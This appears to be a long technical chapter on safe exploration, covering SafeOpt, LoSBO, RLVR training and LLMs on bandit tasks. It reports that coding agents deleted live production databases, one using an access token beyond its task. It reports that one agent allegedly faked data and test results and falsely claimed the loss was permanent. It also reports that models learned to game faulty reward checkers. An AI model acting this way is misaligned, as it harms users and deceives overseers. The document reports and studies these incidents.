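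Suppose the threshold is 0.6. SafeOpt can try a setting with an estimate of 0.8 ± 0.1, because its lower bound is 0.7. It cannot try one at 0.7 ± 0.2, whose lower bound is 0.5, although that setting is probably safe. An optimistic algorithm like UCB1 would rate the two equally, since both have an upper bound of 0.9. SafeOpt can still learn about the second setting by testing its neighbors. If those tests change the estimate to 0.72 ± 0.1, the lower bound rises to 0.62 and the setting joins the safe set.

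This is the simpler of two versions. The main version also needs a limit L on how steeply performance can change, called a Lipschitz constant. It certifies a new setting only if a safe setting's lower bound, minus L times the distance between the two settings, is at least h. For example, if L is 2 and h is 0.6, a safe setting with a lower bound of 0.7 is enough to certify every setting within 0.05 of it.

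In each round, SafeOpt updates the safe set and picks out two kinds of setting within it: potential expanders, where a good result could show that new settings are safe, and potential maximizers, which could still turn out to be the best. It then tries the setting from either group with the widest range of plausible values.

Suppose the safe set also contains a setting at 0.95 ± 0.03. The setting at 0.8 ± 0.1 cannot be the best, because its upper bound of 0.9 is below the other's lower bound of 0.92. But if its true performance is close to 0.9, further trials could show that settings up to 0.15 away are safe. Its range is also wider, so SafeOpt tries it first. A simpler algorithm that always picks the highest upper bound within the safe set would choose the setting at 0.95. In tests on 100 random functions, that algorithm sometimes got stuck because it never tested mediocre settings at the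 edge of the safe set.

Sui and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability such as 99%, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting and eventually comes close to the best setting it can safely reach, which may not be the best one overall. If a setting worth 1.2 lies beyond an unsafe region worth 0.4, SafeOpt will not cross that region and will find only the peak of 0.9 on the near side.

SafeOpt was also run on recorded data from rats with spinal injuries. The settings were patterns of electrical stimulation, and bad ones could be painful. An ordinary upper-confidence-bound algorithm soon chose an unsafe pattern, while SafeOpt safely explored a large share of the patterns it could reach.

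### Thirty flights with a real drone

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, used SafeOpt to tune a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. They adjusted two numbers, called gains, in the rule that controls the drone's position along one axis:

desired tilt = k₁ × (position − target) + k₂ × velocity.

In each trial, the drone had five seconds to move to a new position one meter away while overhead cameras tracked it. The score penalized errors in position, leftover movement, tilt and large control commands. SafeOpt could choose from 10,000 combinations of gains between −0.6 and 0.1, including positive gains that were certain to cause a crash. It started with both gains at −0.4, where the drone flew poorly but stably. Slightly lower gains made the drone unstable.

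The researchers assumed that changing a gain by 0.05 to 0.1 could greatly change performance. Under their kernel, the correlation in performance between two settings is 0.95 if they differ by 0.01 in one gain, but 0.14 if they differ by 0.1. Even a noise-free measurement at one setting would therefore reduce the standard deviation of the performance estimate by 69% at a setting 0.01 away, but by only 1% at a setting 0.1 away. This keeps SafeOpt from making large jumps between settings.

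Over 30 flights, SafeOpt never tried a setting that fell below the safety threshold. The first three trials, which were close together, established a small safe region. Later trials spread out to enlarge it, then concentrated around the best gains, which moved the drone quickly and smoothly to its target. Ordinary Bayesian optimization, which uses the same kind of model without a safety test, would have started by setting both gains to 0.1, which makes the drone unstable, because the model was most uncertain there.

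Thirty safe flights are encouraging, but they can't establish a very low failure rate. If each flight independently had a 10% chance of failure, 30 in a row would still succeed about 4% of the time. The safety threshold was also based on performance rather than crashes. Berkenkamp and colleagues argue that a setting that scores above the threshold is likely to be stable, because unstable control usually scores much worse.

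Their version also gave up the original proof of safety. They dropped the Lipschitz constant because it was one more number to tune, and they set β to 2. In the original theory, the range extends √βₜ standard deviations on either side of the estimate, with

βₜ = 2B + 300·γₜ·ln³(t/δ).

Here t is the number of trials, δ is the allowed chance of failure, γₜ measures how much t trials can reveal, and B is a limit on how rough the function is. With δ = 1% and γₜ = 1, the range at the 30th trial extends more than 390 standard deviations in each direction. With ranges that wide, SafeOpt would hardly ever leave its starting point.

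### A guarantee that depends on an unknown number

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report that every implementation of SafeOpt they knew of had replaced the theoretical β with a convenient value, such as 2, 3 or 4. To test how this affects safety, they ran SafeOpt on artificial functions whose true values they knew. On one function, setting β to 2 led to at least one unsafe trial in 2,862 of 10,000 runs.

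Newer theory gives much narrower ranges than the original formula, but it still requires an upper limit B on the function's norm, a number that grows with the function's size and roughness as measured by the kernel. Each range must extend at least B standard deviations either way. The test function's true norm was 10, and with B = 10, none of the 10,000 runs had unsafe trials. With B = 2.5, 1,338 runs had unsafe trials, even though the guarantee was supposed to hold with 99% probability.

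The table gives results for 100 functions, with 10,000 runs of 20 trials on each. Final performance is the chosen setting's margin above the safety threshold, as a fraction of the largest margin any setting could achieve.

| Version | Runs that never got started | Runs with an unsafe trial | Unsafe runs on the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
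| SafeOpt, B too low (2.5) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B correct (10) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, B too high (20) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

Setting the norm bound B too high keeps the drone safe but may leave the tuning stuck at its initial settings. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to turn an engineer's practical knowledge into a reliable value for B. The engineer can't find B by trial and error either, because every trial already has to be safe.

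Their alternative, LoSBO, bases safety only on the slope limit L and a limit E on the measurement noise. After measuring y at one setting, it certifies every other setting for which

y − E − L × distance ≥ h.

Suppose the safety threshold is 0.6, LoSBO measures 0.8 at one setting, the noise is at most 0.05, and the slope is at most 2. True performance at that setting is at least 0.75, so every setting within 0.075 of it is safe. If both limits are correct, this is certain, not just very likely. LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to choose which safe setting to try, so a bad model can waste trials but can't make them unsafe. Engineers can therefore adjust β freely to improve the search.

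An engineer is more likely to know how quickly a drone's performance can change with its settings than an abstract norm. But Fiedler and colleagues calculated the slope limit from the true function and added 10%, which nobody tuning a real machine could do. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that the slope is about as hard to estimate as the norm. There is also no proof that LoSBO will find the best setting within reach, although it explored well in the experiments.

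Other researchers try to estimate the norm during the search. *PACSBO* (2024) removes the need to know it beforehand, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* goes further by proving a safety guarantee for an algorithm that estimates it. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), a follow-up to the work on LoSBO, argues that nobody can currently ensure the safety in practice of SafeOpt-type methods that depend on a numerical bound on the norm. Estimating the norm from data reduces the guesswork but can't remove it, because a function may be smooth wherever the agent has been and drop sharply just outside that region.

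SafeOpt also has to check a finite list of settings. With 100 values per gain, two gains give 10,000 combinations, but five give 10 billion. Fiedler and colleagues avoid the list in another version of LoSBO, which directly searches the safe region around each tested setting.

This much caution isn't always worthwhile. If a crash ends a trial without damaging the robot, accepting a few crashes allows bolder exploration and may lead to better settings. Fiedler and colleagues recommend other methods for that case.

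### Why an agent that must always learn the best policy may destroy itself

SafeOpt never tries a setting it can't reach safely. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) consider agents that won't give up any option and are guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment, meaning any world whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. They prove that, under one assumption about the real world, such an agent will eventually be "destroyed" or "incapacitated".

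The guarantee is only that the agent's expected future reward will approach the best possible from wherever the agent now is. Like R-MAX's guarantee, it still holds after the agent falls into a trap.

To illustrate the proof, suppose the agent pulls a lever 1,000 times and then never again. There is a computable world that behaves exactly like the real one until the 1,001st pull, which brings the maximum reward forever. The agent never sees any evidence against this world, just as with the decoys in the bandit problem. In that world, the agent would have the same experiences and also stop after 1,000 pulls, so it would always fall short of the best possible reward. That would break the guarantee, so the agent has to pull the lever again. The same argument applies after any number of pulls.

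The agent must therefore keep trying every finite plan it can, including dangerous ones. If each attempt at a dangerous plan has a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of survival is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. It can survive forever only if it eventually loses every real opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability to become incapable of harming itself. The term wouldn't suit a chess program, which never had an opportunity to destroy itself.

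The result depends on several conditions:

- **No permanent near-maximum reward.** In the real world, no course of action may lead to almost the highest possible reward forever, because an agent that found one could stop exploring. This is a plausible assumption. Cohen and colleagues add that all existing agents with the guarantee face the same fate even without it.
- **Every computable environment.** This condition does most of the work. A designer who can rule out worlds where the thousandth jump off a cliff brings endless reward doesn't need an agent that checks. SafeOpt rules out such worlds by assuming that performance changes smoothly, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Its safety then depends on whether that assumption is true.
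- **Unlimited time and no restarts.** The theorem describes what eventually happens and gives no estimate of how soon. A machine that its owner retires after five years might never reach that point.

One alternative is an agent that explores only when it expects to gain more than it loses. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing at first, but may start to give 1 at some unknown time. The agent begins with a 50% belief that this will never happen, and it discounts rewards by 10% per step. Testing the second action once early on raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. But if that action still gives nothing at step 100, the agent becomes 99% sure that it never will. Another test would then lower the expected value to 0.455 or less, so the agent stops exploring, which avoids endless risk but may cause it to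 miss a permanent improvement.

Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs help. Its exploration is as safe as the mentor's actions, but the agent can still make a fatal mistake when it acts alone on a wrong belief.

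They tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid where about a fifth of the cells were traps that gave a large penalty forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps and earned more reward on average than the mentor or any of three agents that explored for themselves. One of these, Inq, kept exploring until it fell into a trap. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) had introduced Inq with the strongest optimality guarantee of any reinforcement learning agent at the time.

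### Coding agents that deleted live databases

Software agents can also take irreversible actions. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, a platform for building software. According to Lemkin's posts, reported by Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database during a freeze that was supposed to prevent changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

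The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page adds that the agent reportedly produced fake data and test results, and wrongly claimed that the database could not be restored. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried anyway and recovered the data. The loss might have become permanent if Lemkin had believed the agent.

A similar incident in April 2026 is better documented because the cloud provider, Railway, published its own account. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing, when it had trouble with login credentials. According to Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete a live storage volume. The volume also held the backups. Live Science's *I violated every principle I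 was given* reports that the deletion took nine seconds, and that rental firms lost reservations and couldn't find records for arriving customers.

When the founder, Jer Crane, asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and hadn't checked. Jacobs quotes this reply in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. A language model's explanation of its own mistake may not describe the real cause, but Railway's account independently confirms the command and the token.

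The agent had none of SafeOpt's protections. It had no safe set, because its token allowed far more than its task required. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* points out that written safety instructions didn't restrict what it could do. A guess that a volume belongs to the test system is like an estimate without a lower bound, since it ignores how bad the result could be if the guess is wrong. There was also no trial run or confirmation step that might have exposed the mistake.

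Users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on Railway's website, but deletions by direct command took effect immediately. Another customer had lost a volume this way on 13 April, according to *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum. Railway eventually recovered PocketOS's data, and Tom's Hardware reports that the 48-hour window now covers both kinds of deletion. An undo window is more dependable than asking an agent to judge the risk, because it works even when the agent is confident and wrong, as long as someone notices in time.

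Previewing an agent's changes helps only if someone reads the preview. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course platform DataTalks.Club, used an agent with Terraform, a tool that can list its planned changes before making them. He let the agent produce the list and carry it out without reviewing it himself, according to a passage quoted in an online discussion, *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (dsr12, 2026). Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the live system was confused with duplicates that were safe to delete (Fortune, 2026). The command wiped the platform's live infrastructure. The database was later restored, as Grigorev describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, written under the name alexeyondata.

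Lost data can't always be fully recovered. *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one in July 2026, and that backups restored only part of the data. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware) describes a show that couldn't air after a finished season and months of work were lost.

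## Training language models on answers a program can check

A wrong answer to a mathematics problem does no harm, so a language model can make millions of mistakes in training, as long as its answers are easy to mark. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several answers to each question, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. For mathematics, the program compares the final answer with an answer key, and for code, it runs a set of tests. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the term to the training recipe for the model Tülu 3 and credit DeepSeek-R1 with popularizing the approach, which most open reasoning models now use.

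The model explores only through random sampling. It draws one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, so eight attempts at the same question usually differ. The marking program is the verifier, and its mark is the reward, so any marking error directly affects what the model learns.

### One group of eight answers

The most common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It compares each answer with the other answers to the same question and calculates an advantage:

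advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Suppose two of eight answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes every token in the right answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. It therefore reinforces a useless step in a right answer as strongly as the step that solved the problem.

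| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to punish |

Training reinforces a correct answer most strongly when it is the only one in its group, which helps the model keep a lucky discovery. But if all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this is most likely on the hardest questions, where the model most needs new methods. A model that solves a question once in 100 attempts gets all eight answers wrong 92% of the time. Montezuma's Revenge poses the same sparse-reward problem, but here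 the model has no archive of half-finished attempts to return to.

*Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) reports an extreme case from November 2026 involving physics problems where a familiar formula no longer applies. For seven of eight mechanisms in one experiment, none of about 8,500 samples earned a reward, so those samples did not change the model.

### How training uses up variety

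Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is 0.69 if two tokens have a 50% chance each, and 0.06 if one has 99% and the other 1%. Entropy usually falls sharply during training, which researchers call entropy collapse. Each success makes similar answers more likely, so the model samples alternatives less often and they have fewer chances to succeed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 training steps and the agent stopped exploring.

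Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted a simple relation between a model's entropy H and its test score R:

R = −a·e^H + b.

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. If a = 40, b = 90 and entropy starts at 0.6, the score starts at 17, reaches 36 when entropy has fallen by half, and reaches its maximum of 50 when entropy is zero. The score rises as the model's variety falls, and stops rising when no variety is left. According to a June 2025 summary, entropy fell by 73% in the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, and the models made 76% of their eventual gains in those steps. Constants fitted to the first 36 steps predicted scores over the next 200 to within about 1%.

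Entropy falls because training mostly reinforces tokens the model already favored, which narrows the distribution. Reinforcing an unlikely token widens it, but this happens far less often.

Researchers have tried several remedies:

- **An entropy bonus** adds a reward for variety to the training objective. *CE-GPPO* (2025) describes this as a common approach, but Cui and colleagues found the standard version ineffective.
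- **Clip-higher** relaxes a limit on how far training can raise a token's probability before the token stops contributing to the update. With a limit of 20%, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, but one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, so the limit holds back rare tokens most. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirms that the upper limit reduces entropy and the lower one increases it.
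- **Clip-Cov and KL-Cov**, from Cui and colleagues, act on the small share of tokens that reduce entropy most. The first leaves some of them out of the update, and the second penalizes large changes to them.

verl's *Recipe* (June 2025) reported average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks for a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters. GRPO scored 45.8, clip-higher 47.2, Clip-Cov 50.3 and KL-Cov 52.2. On a model with 7 billion parameters, KL-Cov beat GRPO by only two points. Alibaba has since replaced Qwen2.5 with newer models, including Qwen3, which several of the 2026 experiments below use. The gains still suggest that the fitted ceiling comes from the training method and isn't a fixed limit on the model.

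Too much entropy can also harm training. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes entropy explosion, in which the model's choices become so random that noise drowns out the learning signal.

### New abilities or sharper old ones

This training may teach a model to solve new problems, or it may only make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. To tell which, researchers usually measure pass@k, the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in k attempts.

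Suppose that before training, a model solves one question 50% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 95% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 26% to 47.5%. With 256 attempts on each, however, the untrained model almost certainly solves both questions, while the trained model solves only the first.

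*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025) found that trained models solved more problems than untrained ones when given one attempt, but fewer when given tens or hundreds. This held across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, mostly with Qwen2.5 models. In one training run, the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. Lucky guesses don't explain the result, because among the hardest grade-school problems that the untrained model could solve, 24 of 25 had at least one correct answer with sound reasoning. The trained model's lower entropy explains only part of the result, because making its sampling more random didn't restore the lost coverage.

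They left open whether much longer training would change this. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues) argued in May 2025 that it can. According to Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, it argues that prolonged training lets a model solve some problems that the starting model failed even with extensive sampling. But Abdulsalam and colleagues add that, with an ordinary language model, it is usually unclear whether a behavior was absent before training, rare, or already in the training text.

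Their own experiment, from July 2026, removes that doubt and is the strongest evidence for new strategies. They trained a small network from scratch to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time, such as shortening "ae" to "c" or "bc" to "a". They then rewarded the network only when it reduced a long string to the right single letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens.

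Before reinforcement learning, the network solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine steps, for example by turning "bae" straight into "a". Qwen3-4B showed a similar change when simplifying logic circuits. In four groups of 40 problems that were too long for the step-by-step method, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 within 16 attempts, while its starting version rarely solved any in 1,024. The trained model also used one shortcut that nobody had demonstrated and training had never required, and applied it correctly in 7 of 9 circuits.

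These procedures are new, but they combine steps the model could already perform, and only the length limit had kept it from solving the harder problems. The string-rewriting network never reliably developed the shortcuts when its earlier training had rarely included several shortening steps in a row.

The evidence from agents that use tools is weaker. In April 2026, Zhai, Shao and colleagues tested a Qwen2.5 agent on questions that need two searches, the second depending on the first (*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*). With 64 attempts, the agent trained by reinforcement learning solved 81 of 100 questions and the untrained one solved 77. The trained agent solved five questions that the untrained one missed and missed one that the untrained one solved, which could easily be chance. A version trained to imitate expert searches on the same questions solved only 73, and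 its gap from the reinforcement-trained agent is harder to dismiss as chance. On mathematics without tools, both the reinforcement-trained and untrained agents solved 84. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent did better in two attempts than its untrained version did in 16, but 16 attempts are too few to show that the untrained version lacked the ability.

The best evidence for the opposing view comes from *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (autumn 2026), which examined 29 grade-school problems that a model got right only after training. Given up to 64 attempts at each problem, the untrained model solved all 29.

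Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, had an untrained Qwen3-4B write answers to 120 problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. They replaced a token only where the trained version's first choice differed from the untrained version's. These replacements made up about 4% of the text but recovered 90.5% of the gain from training, raising accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained version. Forcing answers to begin with "Alright", as the trained version's do, recovered 35% of the gain.

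This shows that the untrained model can carry out most of the reasoning once something else makes a few decisions for it, but not that it could make those decisions itself. When Zhang and colleagues used the model's own first choices at the same places, accuracy reached only 14.7%. A method that only strengthened the model's existing preferences gave no consistent gain on these problems.

Studies of the models' internals haven't settled the dispute either. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) found that training raised the first-try accuracy of a small model, OLMo-2-1B, from 58.0% to 61.3%, but its internal signals of arithmetic errors stayed the same. The share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts rose slightly, from 94.5% to 96.9%, so training doesn't always narrow what a model can solve. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty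 in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), however, found 13 internal features linked to reasoning that emerged only during training.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. If a solution needs five steps and a model gets each one right 10% of the time, it will find the whole solution about once in 100,000 attempts. Practice on easier problems might raise each step to 90%, and the whole solution to 59%. In a test with 1,024 attempts, this would look like a new ability, although training had improved only the individual steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes essentially this argument for new abilities. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) finds that training builds new combinations only when the model already has the component skills.

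This also suggests how to help with questions that a model never solves:

- **Reward the steps.** In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a model almost never produced the target behavior, with a chance of about 0.5%. Training on the final result alone failed, but rewards for partial progress raised the rate to nearly 50%.
- **Show a few solutions.** Cai, Fang and colleagues had a stronger model write solutions to 20 questions at or just beyond the edge of what the learner could solve, trained the learner on them, and then continued with GRPO. After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points above the untrained models', while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher supplied some of the new methods here, so this isn't evidence that reinforcement learning finds them alone.

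Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models of one family. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use Qwen, and few of the models exceed 32 billion parameters. Some Qwen results are hard to interpret. Random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, while correct rewards improved it by 29.1. One possible reason is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of a problem, it could reproduce the rest from memory for 55% of the problems, compared with 4% for Llama 3.1.

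### When the checker is wrong

Checkers sometimes reject right answers and sometimes accept wrong ones. Programs that compare a final answer with a key err mostly by rejecting right answers, for example because "0.5" doesn't match "1/2". In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. Tests for code err more often by accepting wrong answers. For more than a quarter of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, an automated search found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Language models used as judges also tend to accept wrong answers, and some have approved an answer consisting of a single colon.

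Checker errors do the most damage on hard questions. If only one of eight answers is right and the checker rejects it, all eight are marked wrong and the model learns nothing from the correct answer. If all eight are wrong and the checker accepts one, that answer gets an advantage of 2.65, the largest in the table.

Random checking errors are fairly harmless. If a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones, a right answer earns an average reward of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.1, so the difference that drives learning shrinks from 1 to 0.6. In a 2025 experiment, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on MATH-500 when the marks on 40% of questions were reversed, against 76% with correct marks. Models differ in how much error they tolerate, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

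An error that the model can learn to trigger is much more dangerous. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (May 2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues added faults to a perfect arithmetic checker. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model added the word to mostly sound working, and accuracy stalled at 64%, compared with 86% under the correct checker. When the trigger was "python", the model wrote computer code that it couldn't run and made up the result, and accuracy fell below 1%. Training makes the trigger more common, so accuracy can collapse even if the checker accepts very few wrong answers at first. Measuring the checker's error rate before training therefore isn't enough to rule out a collapse.

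A checker that wrongly rejected answers in a particular format mostly delayed training, because the model learned to avoid that format. When the checker rejected every correct answer in English, one model started answering in Chinese. But a model can avoid these rejections only if it can find another way to give the right answer.

A checker can also accurately test the wrong thing. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and asked for the rule that separated them, such as "eastbound trains carry a red car". The ordinary checker tested only whether an answer sorted the given trains correctly, so a list of the eastbound trains passed. Their stricter checker renamed the trains and cars, so a list of the original names failed but a real rule still worked.

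In these April 2026 tests, GPT-5-mini gave no such lists at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 gave none. The models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show that RLVR was the cause. Helff and colleagues got better evidence by training two copies of the same model, one with each checker. The copy trained with the ordinary checker increasingly gave answers that failed the stricter one, while the other copy hardly ever did.

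Training scores can't show whether a model is exploiting the checker's errors, because an exploited error and a real success earn the same reward. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the information available during training is generally not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers. Their correction uses separate audits of whether answers are right.

Developers can also test the checker before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) does this by feeding it unusual answers to expose its faults. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses false rejections. A small model rechecks about 10% of rejections to estimate how often the checker wrongly rejects an answer, and training corrects for this error. Rechecking rejections doesn't protect against a trigger that makes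 the checker accept wrong answers.

Egashira and colleagues switched between the faulty checker and a perfect one during training. Using the perfect checker on every tenth step was enough to make learning slow down instead of plateau. Preventing collapse required the perfect checker on every second step, and the model still kept producing the trigger.

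## Language models playing slot-machine games

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, but an agent in everyday use usually has to learn from results while its weights stay fixed. Everything it has learned about the task is in its prompt. A bandit problem tests this kind of learning directly. A program describes the arms and the results so far, the model chooses an arm, and the program adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again.

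### Early models that dropped the best arm

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a choice of five buttons. One paid off 60% of the time and the others 40%. They wrote 32 versions of the prompt by varying five features, such as whether it hinted at the need to explore and whether it listed every result or only each button's average.

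In more than 60% of runs with the simplest prompt, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best button early on and never returned to it in 500 rounds. The greedy rule fails in the same way. Some other set-ups had the opposite fault and kept choosing all five buttons about equally often.

The only combination that worked was GPT-4 with a prompt that hinted at exploring, summarized the results and asked the model to reason before answering. It earned about as much as Thompson sampling, but failed when the summary was removed. GPT-4 could therefore choose sensibly once a program had summarized the results. Such summaries are easy to produce for five buttons but much harder for tasks where situations rarely repeat.

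Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied why Google's Gemma 2 models explore too little. Given 10 buttons and 50 rounds, the larger models tried only 65% of the buttons on average, and hardly any new ones after the tenth round. With 20 buttons, they tried 45%. The smallest model mostly copied whichever action appeared most often in its prompt, even if the reward was low. The models' written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but when it was correct they still took the greedy action in 64% of cases. Reinforcement learning on the game's rewards made them explore more and narrowed this gap between reasoning and action, though their exploration was still not optimal.

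*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports a similar gap in newer models on biochemical tasks. How much a model said it would explore was almost uncorrelated with how much information its actions gained. The failure disappeared when the researchers removed the record of past trials from the prompt.

### How people explore

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of exploration. In directed exploration, a person deliberately picks the option they know less about. In random exploration, a person chooses less consistently, and so sometimes picks an option that looks worse.

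In each game of the Horizon Task, a participant chooses repeatedly between two slot machines. The experimenter dictates the first four plays, and the participant then gets either one free choice or six. What the participant learns from the first free choice is useful only if more choices follow, so researchers compare that choice in the two conditions to see how the value of information affects exploration.

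In some games, participants see one machine once and the other three times during the dictated plays. If participants with six choices pick the less familiar machine more often, they are using directed exploration. In other games, they see each machine twice, so neither offers more information, and any extra inconsistency in their choices is random exploration.

Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, combined data from 1,392 participants and found both kinds. They then trained neural networks to predict the choices, to check whether the apparent randomness followed patterns that the standard model was too simple to capture. Networks that were told which participant was playing predicted 81.9% of first free choices when there was one choice and 75.9% when there were six. The standard model, fitted to each person, predicted 79.9% and 73.7%, so accuracy fell by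 about six points from one choice to six with both methods.

The gap already appeared in participants' first game, and people became more predictable as their six choices ran out. This is good evidence that people's choices become noisier when exploring is worth more. But choices caused by something the data don't record, such as a passing thought, would also look random.

### Models and people on the same games

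Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, compared models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with people and standard algorithms on two games. The first, which 45 people had played, had two arms with fixed average rewards and lasted 10 rounds. The second, which 31 people had played, had four arms whose average rewards drifted over 300 rounds.

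The researchers described each player's choices with a formula in which the probability of choosing arm k is proportional to

exp(β·[Qₖ + φ·Sₖ + ρ·(1 if k was the last arm chosen, otherwise 0)]).

Q is the arm's estimated reward and S is the uncertainty of that estimate. A higher φ means more directed exploration, a lower β means more random exploration, and ρ measures the tendency to repeat a choice.

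People playing the four-arm game have values close to β = 0.17, φ = 0.9 and ρ = 5.4. Suppose a player with these values has only two arms to choose from, a familiar one with an estimated reward of 60 ± 2 and a neglected one at 57 ± 6. On estimated reward alone, the player would pick the neglected arm 38% of the time. The bonus for uncertainty raises this to 53%, but if the player has just chosen the familiar arm, the habit of repeating lowers it to 31%.

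In the two-arm game, basic models chose more randomly than people and did little directed exploration. Asking them to think out loud, or turning on built-in reasoning, generally made them more like people. OpenAI's o3-mini explored in a more directed and less random way than people. These behaviors had little effect on earnings, because the differences in regret were about one wrong choice.

In the drifting game, people had the lowest regret. Even with reasoning, the models did almost no directed exploration, and φ was negative for several of them, meaning that they avoided arms whose rewards were uncertain. This can increase regret, because a neglected arm may have improved. Reasoning still reduced regret substantially, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 came close to people and beat the standard algorithms. Those algorithms were fairly easy to beat here because they assume that average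 rewards stay fixed.

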